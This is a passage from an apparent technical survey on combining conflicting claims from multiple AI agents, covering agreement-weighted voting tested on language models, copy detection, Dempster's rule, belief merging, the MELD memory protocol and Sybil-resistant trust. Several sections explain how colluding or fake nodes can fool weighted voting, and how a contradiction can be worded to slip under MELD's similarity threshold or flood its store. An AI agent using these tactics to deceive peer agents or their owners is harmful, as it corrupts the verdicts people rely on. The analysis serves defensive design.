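Rozza and colleagues ran the fullest recent test of the loop on language models. They gave nine models, each with at most 3 billion parameters, 1,560 questions on general knowledge, science, everyday situations and grade-school mathematics. The models' overall accuracy ranged from 24% to 75%. Each model gave one main answer and eight sampled ones, to show how its answers were spread. The researchers estimated one reliability for each model on half of the questions, without using the correct answers, and tested the resulting weights on the other half. They repeated this with ten different splits.

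The table shows the percentage of questions the group got right. For comparison, the middle column uses weights calculated from the right answers.

| What each model contributes | Equal weights | Weights from right answers | Weights from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 63.0 | 73.0 | 72.3 |
| Most common of its eight samples | 63.1 | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| Shares of all eight samples | 71.4 | 76.2 | 76.9 |

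Weights estimated from agreement did about as well as weights estimated from an answer key. Their 0.6-point lead in the last row is indistinguishable from noise once the analysis accounts for re-estimating the weights on fresh data. The weighted method helped most on the one-third of questions where at least one model gave the right answer but that answer was not the clear favorite. A majority vote got 6.2% of these questions right, and the weighted method got 55.5%.

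The best single model scored 75.0%, 2 points less than the whole group. Most of that gap came from the 120 mathematics problems, where that model was weak. On the science and everyday questions, which made up three quarters of the test, the group did no better than its best member. Using the whole group therefore adds little for an owner who knows which node is best, but it lets an owner who doesn't know come close to that node's performance without labelled data.

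Reliability also depends on the subject. One model answered 74% of the mathematics problems correctly, more than any other model, but only 41% of all questions. When Rozza and colleagues estimated reliability separately for each type of question, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 77.3%.

The benefit of learned weights depends on how much the nodes differin quality. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) simulated judges of unequal quality that made independent mistakes. Learned weights raised accuracy from 59.7% to 72.6% in one case and from 52.0% to 61.1% in another. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) used a plain majority vote for its eleven models. It cites earlier studies in which majority voting beat Dawid and Skene's method with 10 to 20 fairly good annotators, because the more complex method overfitted to noise.

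*Best-of-∞* (2025) objects that the method assumes the most frequent answer is correct and needs a fixed list of answers. The first objection is too strong. The loop usually starts from the majority's view but can overturn it, as it did on package 4. Rozza and colleagues avoid the second problem by using the models' own answers as the list. This works for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but with free text someone would first have to decide which answers mean the same thing.

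The starting point matters more than these average results suggest. When each model gave a single answer, the loop worked from a starting reliability of 0.6, but from 0.3 it settled every time on a solution that rated the strongest models as unreliable, and accuracy fell to about 8%. That solution fitted the pattern of answers better than the useful one did, so a better fit does not prove that a solution is more accurate. The final probabilities were also far too high. With all eight samples, the method's average confidence was 99.1%, while its accuracy was 76.9%.

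### Detecting copies by their shared mistakes

The loop treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, but nodes also agree when one copies another. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, cites a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and false news of a second United Airlines bankruptcy, which both spread from source to source.

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) uses shared mistakes to detect copying between sources. Two good sources will often give the same correct answer independently, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake independently if there are many possible wrong answers. Suppose two sources each make mistakes 20% of the time, and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sources are independent, the probability that both give the right answer is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64,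 and the probability that both give the same wrong answer is 0.2 × 0.2/10 = 0.004. If one copies 80% of its answers from the other, these probabilities become 0.768 and 0.161. A shared right answer therefore multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while a shared mistake multiplies them by about 40.

When the method detects likely copying, it gives the copier's vote less weight. It then re-estimates the true answers and the sources' accuracies. The new estimates change which shared answers count as mistakes.

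For AI agents, this test has two limitations. First, yes-or-no claims provide much less evidence of copying, because there is only one way to be wrong. If the same example had only one possible wrong answer, a shared mistake would make copying only about 4 times as likely. Nodes that give reasons provide more to compare, such as the same non-existent file name. Second, language models often make the same mistakes without copying, so the test may flag honest nodes. That matters less if the owner only wants to avoid counting the same error twice, but more if being flagged lowers a node's trust weight.

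### How colluding nodes make themselves look reliable

None of the models in these tests was trying to deceive the others. Suppose instead that R, S and T belong to one attacker and always give the same wrong answer, while P and Q are always right. Each wrong answer starts with 60% of the votes, so the attacker's nodes get a reliability of 60% and the honest ones 40%. The honest nodes' weights are now negative, so their claims count as evidence for the attacker's answer. The estimated probability of that answer is 88% after one round and over 99.99% after two. A plain majority vote would also have given the wrong answer, but the owner would have had a record of the three-to-two split.

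The attacker doesn't need a majority. Suppose three honest nodes are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, while the attacker's two nodes both report the result of one coin toss for each question. Over many yes-or-no questions, the first round estimates a reliability of 0.70 for the attacker's nodes and 0.63 for the honest ones, because the attacker's nodes always give the same answer as each other. The pair's combined weight is 1.69, and that of all three honest nodes is 1.62, so the loop adopts the pair's answer to every question. It is right half the time, whereas a majority vote among the honest nodes alone would be right 78% of the time.

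Copy detection would catch this pair because they share so many mistakes, but it would miss nodes or fake identities that collude only on the one question that matters.

Dependence between nodes can make even unanimity a bad sign. Shapley and Grofman imagine an opponent who deceives exactly one of three voters, though nobody knows which. The other two are each right with probability r. If all three agree, they must all be wrong, because one of them is. With r = 0.9, following the majority is right 81% of the time. Following the majority when the vote is split and rejecting it when the vote is unanimous is right 82% of the time. This second rule requires knowing how many voters the opponent has deceived.

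Their more practical suggestion is to divide voters into blocs whose members may influence one another but not voters in other blocs. Each bloc makes a decision, then votes as one member with a weight based on its accuracy. If the owner knew that R, S and T were connected, the three would share one vote. Shared ownership would be a sensible basis for such blocs, although an attacker would hide it.

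### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's two doctors

Most of these methods make each node pick an answer, but Jøsang's subjective logic lets a node leave part of its support undecided. In the 1960s, the statistician Arthur Dempster developed a rule for combining such evidence, and Glenn Shafer later built a theory of evidence around it. Each source divides a total support of 1 among sets of possible answers, and any support it assigns to the set {safe, unsafe} favors neither answer.

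To combine two sources, the rule multiplies each amount from one source by each amount from the other, and gives the product to the answers that the two sets have in common. Some pairs of sets have nothing in common, and their products add up to the conflict K. The rule discards these and scales up the rest:

m(A) = [sum of m₁(B) × m₂(C) over all pairs where B and C have exactly A in common] / (1 − K)

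If node 1 assigns 0.8 to "unsafe" and node 2 assigns 0.6, and each leaves the rest undecided, combining them leaves 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 undecided. "Unsafe" gets the other 0.92, and K is zero.

The rule can give poor results when the conflict, K, is large. *A simple view of the Dempster-Shafer theory of evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) criticised the scaling step. In Zadeh's best-known example, one doctor gives a patient a 0.99 probability of meningitis and 0.01 of a brain tumour, while another gives 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. K is therefore 0.9999, and the rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001. This gives the brain tumour a probability of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

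Defenders of the rule reply that the inputs are at fault. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis a probability of exactly zero, and if both are right, only the tumour remains possible. Multiplying ordinary probabilities would give the same result. If each doctor instead assigns 0.98 to the favored diagnosis and 0.01 to the tumour, and leaves 0.01 undecided, the rule gives meningitis and concussion 49% each and the tumour 1.5%.

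This reply matters for networks under attack because a single node can rule out an answer by assigning it 0. If nodes 1, 2 and 5 each assign 0.99 to "unsafe" and 0.01 to "safe", and node 6 assigns 1 to "safe", the combined result is "safe" with certainty. A hundred more honest nodes like these three would not change it. If the receiver treats just 1% of node 6's claim as undecided, the result becomes 99.99% "unsafe". A receiver should therefore discount each claim according to how much it trusts the sender before applying the rule, as node 4 did with node 1's advice.

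Another reply is to use a different rule when the sources cannot both be reliable. The disjunctive rule assumes only that at least one source is right, and assigns each product to the full set of answers that either source allowed. For the two doctors, it assigns 0.98 to "meningitis or concussion". *Zadeh Example*, a guide to software for such calculations, rebuilds the case as a small network of linked beliefs and gets the same result from Dempster's rule. The answer is less precise, but the patient learns which two diagnoses need a further test.

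Some critics reject Dempster's rule altogether. Dezert, Tchamova and Han built an electronic circuit that combines two sources according to Zadeh's numbers, and report that its output contradicts the rule. The circuit is a physical process that the rule doesn't describe, but it doesn't settle how to combine the claims of two AI agents, because the right rule depends on whether both agents are reliable or only one.

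The conflict K is evidence about whether the sources are reliable. A value of 0.9999 almost certainly means that at least one source is badly wrong or that the two are answering different questions, though it cannot show which. Dempster's rule calculates K but then removes it from the result, so an owner who sees only the final diagnosis cannot tell that the doctors disagreed.

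## Merging conflicting knowledge, or keeping the contradiction on record

A network can remove a conflict from its answer, as Dempster's rule does, or keep it. Some argue that the nodes should end up with a single consistent body of knowledge, because nobody can reason from a store that contains both "safe" and "unsafe". Others argue that the nodes should keep both claims and choose only when somebody needs a decision, because better evidence may arrive before then.

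### Merging by distance

Belief merging, a branch of logic, combines several sets of claims, each consistent on its own, into one consistent set. Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez proposed the standard conditions for it in a series of papers up to 2002. *A Principled Analysis of Merging Operations in Possibilistic Logic* (2013) lists some of them. The result must not contradict itself, and if the original sets are compatible, it must simply contain them all.

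Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis (2011), in *The Strategy-Proofness Landscape of Merging*, describe the usual way to meet these conditions. For every possible combination of answers, one counts how many of a node's answers would have to change to match it. If a node would accept several combinations, the closest one counts. The distance from a combination ω to the whole group is then

d(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ))

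where Kᵢ is node i's set of claims and f is a way of combining the distances, such as their sum or their maximum. The merged result is whichever combination has the smallest d(ω), or all of them if several tie.

Let p be "the package reads the password file" and q be "the package sends data to an outside server". Nodes A and B hold that both are true, and node C holds that both are false.

| Combination | Distance to A | Distance to B | Distance to C | Total | Largest |
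|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both p and q | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Only q | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Minimising the total distance keeps "p and q", the majority's view. Minimising the largest distance gives "exactly one of p and q", which no node believed. That could be a fair compromise if p and q were two features of a shared file format, since no owner would have to give up more than one preference. But no evidence supports it as a finding about what the package does.

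### What each rule gives an attacker

If C belongs to an attacker, he can gain by registering more identities under the rule that minimises the total. If he adds a second node that holds "neither", all four combinations have a total of 4, so the rule can't choose between them. With a third, "neither" wins with a total of 4, against 6 for "both". This vulnerability comes with being a majority rule. By the definition in *A Principled Analysis of Merging Operations in Possibilistic Logic*, the result of a majority rule must include any set of claims that is repeated enough times.

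Extra copies don't change the largest distance, but a rule based on it lets an attacker shift the result with a single node. If a hundred nodes held "p and q" and C alone held "neither", the result would still be "exactly one". The attacker can also gain by exaggerating. Suppose an honest node denies p, q and a third claim, r, while the attacker wants the network to accept p and q but not r. If he claims exactly that, the compromise is exactly one of p and q, which rules out the answer he wants. If he claims r as well, the compromise is "one or two of the three", so the answer he wants remains possible.

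Everaere and her co-authors studied when a member can gain by lying about its own beliefs. They found that this is possible under a version of the largest-distance rule that breaks ties by comparing the next-largest distances, even with two members who have definite views on every question. Minimising the total distance is safer, because a member with a definite view on every question can't gain by misreporting it.

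A more flexible member can gain by hiding an outcome she would accept. In the paper's example, three friends are planning a holiday, and Marie would accept a long one with both sea and mountains. A long holiday by the sea alone, which she doesn't want, ties for first place partly because it is so similar to that plan. When she hides that she would accept the sea-and-mountains plan, the sea-only holiday is further from her stated wishes and no longer ties for first.

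A node gains nothing from such lies if the distance is 0 when it accepts a combination and 1 when it doesn't. Minimising the total distance then selects the combination that the most nodes accept, so an attacker can still change the result by adding fake identities.

Owners could multiply each distance by a trust weight, as in reliability-weighted voting, but this requires knowing whom to trust. Paolo Liberatore of Sapienza University of Rome notes that most work on belief merging assumes equally reliable sources. He distinguishes this from cases where reliability is unequal and cases where it is unknown. A node is usually in the last situation when it receives claims from unfamiliar sources.

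### Majorities that contradict themselves

Voting on each claim separately can produce a contradiction even if every voter is consistent. Let r be "the package leaks passwords", and suppose r is true exactly when p and q are both true.

| Node | p: reads the password file | q: sends data out | r: leaks passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Y | Yes | No | No |
| Z | No | Yes | No |
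| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the two conditions for a leak (p and q), but a majority also denies that there is a leak (r). Voting on p and q and deducing r from the results gives "leak", while voting on r directly gives "no leak", so whoever chooses the procedure decides the verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* traces this problem to a puzzle about three judges deciding whether a defendant broke a contract.

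Changing the voting rule does not entirely avoid the problem. Four conditions seem reasonable: the rule should work whenever each member's opinions are consistent, always return a complete and consistent set of answers, respect unanimity, and decide each claim only from the opinions on that claim. When claims are linked as they are here, only a dictatorship, in which one fixed member decides every claim, meets all four.

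Distance-based merging drops the last condition, so its result is always consistent but may leave the question undecided. In this example, the answers of X, Y and Z tie at a total distance of 4, and "no" to everything has a total of 5. The merged result is that at least one of p and q is true, which doesn't settle whether there was a leak. If the distances count only p and q, X's answers have the smallest total, 2, and become the result. An attacker who can influence which claims are listed can therefore change the verdict without changing any node's opinion.

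### Merging before a language model writes

Language models often merge conflicting claims without an explicit rule, by reading the messages and writing one summary. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, separated the merging from the writing. They used film reviews, and critics openly disagreed on at least one aspect, such as the plot or the pacing, for about 40% of the films. One model extracted each critic's opinion on seven aspects, a distance rule merged the opinions, and a language model only put the result into words.

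Some models, including GPT-5, handled disagreement reasonably well while writing, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse. With explicit merging, the weaker models scored about as well as the stronger ones. This gives owners a reason to do the merging outside the model, where they can also check the arithmetic. However, the film critics were not trying to deceive anyone, and a model still had to extract their opinions correctly. A compromise between their opinions also can't be false in the way that a claim such as "exactly one of p and q is true" can.

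### Accepting only what nobody disputes

An older method pools all the claims, finds the largest subsets that contain no contradiction, and accepts only what follows from all of them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three of four medical experts support vaccine A and one rejects it. The method leaves vaccine A undecided but accepts the experts' undisputed claims about other vaccines.

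Everaere and her co-authors consider it a drawback that the method ignores who made each claim. Under attack, this helps in one way, because a thousand fake identities repeating a claim give it no extra weight. But a single denial is enough to make any claim undecided. The wording of claims also matters, because if a sender submits "p and q" as one claim and someone denies q, p becomes undecided as well.

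### How MELD admits a claim

The method leaves open which of the disputed claims to believe, and a network that takes the second view needs a way to store them. Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues (2026), in *MELD*, describe a protocol for doing this between AI agents that each have their own memory. When a claim arrives, the receiver compares it with what it already holds, using three signals:

- The key is a digest of the claim's wording and scope, such as the jurisdiction it applies to. Two keys match only if both are identical.
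- The similarity measures how close two claims are in meaning. An embedding model turns each claim into a list of numbers and compares the lists, with 1 as the highest score.
- The contradiction signal comes from a small language model trained to detect when one sentence contradicts another.

The receiver then applies the first of these rules that fits:

| Outcome | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
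| Reject | The claim is stale or no longer active | The receiver drops it and records why |
| Insert | No stored claim has the same key or a similarity of at least 0.12 | It becomes a new entry |
| Conflict | It contradicts the best match | Both claims stay, joined by a contradiction link |
| Merge | The context is compatible, and either the keys match or the similarity is at least 0.90 and the sender has enough authority | One claim represents both |
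| Relate | None of the above | Both stay, joined by an ordinary link |

Lovén and colleagues give the example of an EU agent that holds the rule "Customer data must be retained for seven years". A paraphrase from another EU agent has a similarity of 0.93, so the two merge. The identical sentence from the US is only linked to the rule, because it concerns a different jurisdiction. "Customer data must be deleted after two years" has a similarity of 0.86 but contradicts the rule, so the receiver records a conflict.

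In the seven-node example, node 4 already holds "safe" when node 5 sends "unsafe". MELD would probably record this as a conflict and keep both claims. It could also record a conflict between nodes 1 and 3, because the protocol checks for contradiction before it compares contexts. But the contradiction link includes both contexts, so an owner could later see that one test machine had a network connection and the other didn't.

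Every decision produces a record called a Patch, which is the only thing that can change a memory. It contains the outcome, the claim affected, the changes made and the signals behind them. Nodes can publish their Patches so that others can audit them. Each Patch carries an authentication code made with a key the whole group shares, so the code proves that the Patch came from a member of the group but not which member.

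MELD deliberately doesn't decide which of two contradictory claims is true. Lovén and colleagues suggest comparing the sources' authority first, then how recent the claims are, then the weight of evidence. They don't automate this comparison, and they treat the right order as an open question.

### How well MELD detects conflicts

Lovén and colleagues tested the classification on 104 pairs of claims they had constructed, a quarter of them contradictions. The protocol merged only 1 of the 78 pairs it should have kept apart. It found 96% of the contradictions, compared with 23% for an earlier design that looked for contradictions only among nearly identical claims. About a quarter of the pairs it marked as conflicts were not contradictions. The researchers had set the thresholds on nine pairs drawn from the same facts, so these figures may overstate the method's accuracy.

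On 48 more natural pairs, it caught all eight contradictions, but only 38% of its conflict flags were correct, so it also raised about 13 false alarms. Most of the errors are therefore safer than missed contradictions, although somebody still has to review them.

Keeping separate memories didn't make information harder to find. The researchers divided the supporting passages for 200 questions among three memories and then merged them. A search for five facts found 63.0% of those needed, compared with 61.9% with one central store and 59.5% when the memories were pooled without merging duplicates.

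None of these tests included an attacker, and Lovén and colleagues limit their guarantees to non-malicious faults such as crashes and lost connections. Anyone with the group key can publish false claims or pretend to have high authority. An attacker who knows the embedding model could also word a contradiction so that its similarity falls below 0.12. The receiver would then insert the claim as new without testing it for a conflict.

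### Records that converge without a vote

The memories also have to be consistent about which claims are still in force. MELD keeps them consistent with a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a data structure whose copies become identical once they have received the same updates, in any order. Each claim has one of four statuses, from lowest to highest: active, deprecated, overruled and revoked. Nodes only add entries to a set and never overwrite a status. When they exchange data, they combine their sets and use the highest status in the result.

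Suppose node 3 receives an update marking the claim "safe" as deprecated, then one marking it as overruled, while node 4 receives the same two updates in the opposite order. If each node kept only the latest update, node 3 would have "overruled" and node 4 would have "deprecated". If each keeps the set of updates, both have the same two entries, so both read "overruled".

In 30 trials, Lovén and colleagues cut the connection between three machines, gave the two sides different updates and reconnected them. The machines reached the same statuses every time when they used the set, but only 11 times when they kept the latest update. Lost messages are a bigger threat than reordered ones. When 10% of deliveries failed in a simulation with twelve memories, only 12% of the memories agreed. After one round of comparing summaries and requesting missing entries, they all agreed.

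Unlike Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance, this approach needs no quorum. It also avoids the impossibility result of Fischer and colleagues, because no node has to declare the outcome final. The drawback is that an owner can install a package hours before receiving the entry that overrules it.

Memories can agree on the records without resolving the conflict those records describe. If nobody has overruled either "safe" or "unsafe", the memories converge on a record in which both are active. If a mistaken authority overrules "unsafe", they all converge on that mistake. An attacker who can pass as an authority could do lasting harm this way, because honest nodes can't lower a status by adding an entry.

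The links between claims don't necessarily converge either. Lovén and colleagues delivered the same 16 claims in 200 random orders and got 177 different sets of links and statuses. The order also changed the search results for every test query. Two nodes could therefore agree on every claim's status but still find different claims for the same query.

### What a later judgement needs

Keeping both claims is useful only if each comes with enough information to judge it. MELD's data model has fields for a claim's origin, period of validity, context and supporting evidence. Lovén and colleagues also point to PROV, a web standard for describing where information came from. PROV does not specify how to merge claims or whom to trust.

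Knowing a claim's source lets an owner apply trust weights and avoid counting a copied claim twice. If node 4 had recorded that its "safe" came from a review, its owner could use a later warning about that review to find the claims to recheck. MELD's shared key is a serious weakness here because it can't prove whether a claim came from node 5 or node 7. Separate keys or individual signatures would fix this. Lovén and colleagues expect signatures to take less than a millisecond, but they didn't test either fix.

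The record should include the period a claim covers as well as when it arrived. Node 4's claim might be the newest in the store even though its evidence is about version 2.3. The record also needs the context, which explains why nodes 1 and 3 disagree, and any evidence that others can check, such as the file and line that node 5 found.

### Deadlines and floods of false conflicts

A node sometimes has to act before anyone has resolved a conflict between claims. Merging the claims doesn't always help, since an owner can't decide whether to install the package knowing only that "exactly one of p and q" is true. But a node can keep the original claims and calculate a temporary verdict when it needs one. Node 4's weights favoured "unsafe" by 0.75 to 0.25. If it later learns that an attacker controls node 1, it can set that weight to zero and recalculate, which it couldn't do if it had stored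 only the merged answer.

MELD's suggested order is a poor way to settle conflicting claims by a deadline during an attack. If two sources have equal authority, the newer claim wins before anyone considers the evidence, so an attacker only has to publish last. Refusing to act on disputed claims would be safer for a new package, but it would let an attacker block any update, even one that repairs a dangerous flaw, by denying that it is safe.

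An attacker could also flood the store with false conflicts. MELD handles plain repetition well. In a simulation, 128 nodes published the same 26 facts and the receiver's store stayed at 26 active claims, where simple pooling would have left 3,328. But an attacker can make every false claim different. Processing each one takes about 23.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and a shared memory in the tests reached its limit at about 54 claims per second. Searching for a match also slows by 3.8 milliseconds for every 1,000 active claims, so 10,000 false ones would add 38 milliseconds to the time needed to process each new claim.

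Flooding is outside MELD's threat model. With individual signatures, a receiver could limit how many unresolved conflicts each sender may have open at once, but this would do little to stop an owner who could register a thousand senders.

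## Whether trust weights can resist one owner with many identities

An attacker who registers nodes 8 to 20 and has each answer "safe" wins any head count about version 2.4. These extra identities are called Sybil identities. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that it is practically impossible for strangers on a network to prove that they have different owners, so the other nodes cannot rely on asking the newcomers for proof. Unless a trusted authority vouches for identities, one party can always pass as several, except under assumptions about resources that do not hold in any large network.

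### Why nodes cannot tell owners apart

If a node knows its peers only through messages, its one direct way to check that they are distinct is to set them a task too large for a single party. Douceur considers replying to a broadcast within a short time, storing a large amount of unique data, and solving a puzzle that takes a known amount of computation.

These tests measure resources, not ownership. The task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest node to complete, so an attacker with ρ times that node's resources can pass as ρ nodes. For example, in a network that admits laptops, someone with the computing power of a hundred laptops can present a hundred identities.

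Node 4 must also test every identity at once. If it tests newcomers one at a time, the attacker can solve a puzzle as node 8, then use the same machine to solve one as node 9, and continue without limit. Storage tests are a partial exception, because node 4 can keep asking for pieces of the stored data. But then honest nodes must devote most of their disk space to proving that they have the space.

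Letting accepted nodes vouch for newcomers creates another vulnerability. If a newcomer needs q accepted nodes to vouch for it, an attacker with q accepted identities can admit as many more as he likes. Even an attacker with the resources of one weak node can exploit honest nodes that run their tests at different times. Suppose there are 100 honest nodes and a newcomer needs five to vouch for it. The attacker presents one identity to the first five nodes, a different one to the next five, and so on until he has presented 20. Each identity then has five honest nodes vouching for it, so every node accepts all 20.

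This undermines the fault bound, which counts identities. Douceur estimates that if each attacker can present g identities, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty identities tolerates only a fraction φ/g of faulty owners. For φ = 1/3 and g = 10, that is one owner in thirty. The exact figure is nearer one in twenty, because fake identities also enlarge the network. Twenty honest nodes and one attacker with ten identities make 30 nodes, a third of them Byzantine. In the software example, the attacker's original two nodes and thirteen new ones give him 15 of 20 votes, enough to form a quorum without any honest node.

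Some systems avoid the problem by relying on an authority without saying so. A system that identifies nodes by their internet addresses, for example, relies on the organisations that allocate those addresses. Douceur warns that this protection can disappear when someone else changes the allocation rules for an unrelated reason. He cites a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses that would have weakened an existing storage network.

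### Why newcomers pay for cheap names

An owner can also use identities one after another. Node 7's beta rating is 0.29 and a stranger's is 0.5, so node 7's owner can improve his rating by registering again under a new name. Under EigenTrust he would gain nothing, because node 7 and a stranger both have a trust weight of zero. The drawback is that other nodes trust honest newcomers no more than a known cheat.

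*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) proves that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. In its model, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperating partner gets 2, and the partner loses 1. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

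Players can sustain almost complete cooperation by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round, as long as no one can change names. This stops working if changing names is free, because a cheat comes back under a new name and everyone cooperates with him again.

The remedy is to make newcomers pay dues. A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who is allowed to cheat him some of the time. Anyone who cheats and changes his name has to pay these dues again, which cancels his gain. The average payoff per round falls from 1 to about

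1 − α/(2 − α)

With α = 0.1, players stay for ten rounds on average and earn about 0.95 per round, so each loses roughly half a point over their stay. The loss is small, but part of it falls on players who have done nothing wrong. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally cheat by mistake, no stable set of strategies does noticeably better. If nobody made mistakes, everyone could threaten to stop cooperating forever after a single offence, but occasional mistakes would soon trigger that threat and end all cooperation.

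Players in this model use one name at a time, but dues don't limit how many names one owner can hold. An attacker who wants thirteen nodes at once can pay the dues thirteen times and then use all the names together. He will do so if the attack is worth more than thirteen sets of dues.

### What fake identities gain under EigenTrust

Trust weights take a different approach, in which an identity has no influence until somebody trusts it. EigenTrust's scores satisfy t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap, where a is the share of trust that returns to the pre-trusted nodes at each step. Suppose an attacker's group contains no pre-trusted node and its members trust only one another. Let T be the group's total score. Let x be the trust that honest nodes pass to it, which is each honest node's score times the weight it gives the group, added up over all honest nodes. At each step the group receives x from outside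 and T from its own members, and a fraction 1 − a of both stays with it:

T = (1 − a)(x + T), which gives T = x(1 − a)/a

If one honest node with a score of 0.2 gives the group a tenth of its trust, x is 0.02. With a = 0.1, the group's total is 0.02 × 9 = 0.18. The number of identities doesn't appear in the formula, so the total is the same whether two identities hold 0.09 each or two thousand hold 0.00009 each.

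This is an advantage over equal votes, because the attacker has to win trust from honest nodes and can't just register more of his own. But the group increases its score by keeping that trust inside. An honest node that received the same 0.02 and passed its trust to outsiders who returned none of it would score only 0.018, a tenth of the group's score.

The attacker needs only one extra identity for this. Suppose the attacker's main node receives the 0.02 and exchanges all its trust with a single helper. The main node's score rises from 0.018 to 0.095, and the helper gets 0.085. Adding more helpers would only divide the 0.085 among them. Raising a to 0.3 cuts the group's total from 9x to 2.3x, but it also leaves more trust with the pre-trusted nodes, regardless of which nodes deserve it.

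Having many identities can still help the attacker increase x. Each identity can earn a little trust by doing small favours for different honest nodes, and all of that trust flows into the same group.

They matter much more if the network has no pre-trusted nodes and instead spreads p evenly over everyone. If the group's share of p is P, its total becomes

T = P + x(1 − a)/a

With 100 honest nodes and 900 fake ones, P is 0.9, so the attacker holds 90% of all trust even if no honest node trusts him. EigenTrust's protection against fake identities therefore depends on choosing the pre-trusted nodes well.

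### Cheng and Friedman's theorem

Cheng and Friedman (2005) showed in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that this dependence extends beyond EigenTrust. They call a reputation function symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of trust between nodes, not on the nodes' names. A function is sybilproof if no owner can improve their standing by creating extra identities. They proved that no symmetric function is sybilproof, except trivial ones such as a function that gives every node the same score.

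The proof uses a copy of the whole network. In the three-node example, A scores 0.417, B 0.333 and C 0.250 when EigenTrust has no pre-trusted nodes. C's owner can register three new identities, A′, B′ and C′, and give them the same trust weights among themselves that A, B and C have. The network now has two identical halves, so a symmetric function must give A′ the same score as A. The owner of the lowest-ranked node now also has a node that ties for first place. The same construction works in a network of any size.

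To resist the trick, a function has to treat some node as special before using the trust weights. EigenTrust does this with its pre-trusted nodes, but an asymmetric function is not automatically sybilproof. In the earlier example, the helper still raised the attacker's main node from 0.018 to 0.095. Traupman describes the weakness of symmetric functions as theoretical, and the theorem does not quantify how much an attacker gains in practice, but the example with 900 fake nodes suggests that an attacker can gain nearly everything.

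Cheng and Friedman also describe functions that resist one owner with many identities. These functions measure trust relative to one node by following paths of trust outwards from it. They are safe if lengthening a path never increases its value and splitting a path in two never increases the total.

Maximum flow is an example. Suppose each trust link is a pipe whose capacity is the number of good dealings minus bad ones. Node 4 has a pipe of capacity 6 to node 1 and one of capacity 2 to node 3. Node 3 mistakenly trusts node 7 and has a pipe of capacity 5 to it. This pipe is an attack edge, a trust link from an honest node to one the attacker controls. At most 2 units can flow from node 4 to node 7, because all of that flow must pass through the pipe from node 4 to node 3. If the attacker adds a hundred identities behind node 7, each of them can also receive at most 2.

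This limits each identity's score but not their total. If node 4 calculates the flow to each of the hundred identities separately, each can score 2, for a total of 200 against node 1's 6. Node 4 has to calculate a single flow to all of them, as Advogato did, so that they share the 2 units. Vote-counting systems built on this idea can limit an attacker to about one false vote per attack edge.

The same pipes also limit honest votes. Only eight units can leave node 4, so it can count at most eight votes from a network of thousands. Node 4 could widen the pipes near itself to let in more honest votes, but then a mistake by node 1 or node 3 would let in more false votes too.

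### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

SybilGuard, which Haifeng Yu and his co-authors presented in 2006, uses links between nodes to decide whether to admit an identity at all. It assumes that links represent real acquaintance between people. An attacker can create any number of identities and link them to one another, but he has to deceive a real person to link one to an honest node. If he has few of these links, called attack edges, a random walk that starts among honest nodes will rarely enter his part of the network.

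The procedure works as follows:

1. Each node makes a fixed random table that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one. A route that arrives by a given link always leaves by the same partner.
2. Each node starts a route of w steps along each of its links, and the nodes on the way record who started it.
3. To judge a stranger, a node checks whether its own routes cross the stranger's. It accepts the stranger if most of them do.

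In a network of n honest nodes, the route length w is roughly √n × log n. Routes of that length between honest nodes almost always cross, for the same reason that a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two with the same birthday.

A fake identity's routes must pass through an attack edge to cross an honest node's routes. Because the tables are fixed, all routes that go through the same attack edge at the same step continue along the same path, and the nodes on that path record only one identity for them. Each attack edge therefore admits at most w fake identities, however many the attacker creates. In a simulated network of a million nodes, w was about 2,000.

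SybilLimit, from 2008, reduces the number of fake identities admitted per attack edge by replacing the long routes with many short ones of about log n steps. Two nodes compare only the last link of each route. With enough routes, two honest nodes are very likely to share a final link, and a short route is less likely to cross an attack edge. SybilLimit also limits how many strangers a node can accept based on any one of its routes. In a network of a million, it admits around 10 to 30 fake identities per attack edge. An attacker with 1,000 attack edges could then add 10,000 to 30,000 identities, or 1% to 3% of the network, compared with two million at 2,000 per edge.

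These guarantees depend on honest nodes being connected well enough that a short random walk from any of them can end almost anywhere among them. In 2010, Abedelaziz Mohaisen and colleagues found that in real social networks such walks need many more steps than the designers had assumed. With short routes, honest people in close-knit groups may fail the test, but longer routes let in more fake identities.

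Bimal Viswanath and colleagues found a related weakness in the same year. Several of these methods work largely by identifying the community around the node doing the judging, so they treat a village whose residents mostly know one another much like a cluster of fake accounts.

Real attackers don't necessarily build such clusters. A 2011 study of more than 600,000 fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, found that very few were linked to other fakes. They had befriended ordinary users instead. A limit of 10 to 30 fake identities per attack edge doesn't stop an attacker whose identities each have their own attack edges.

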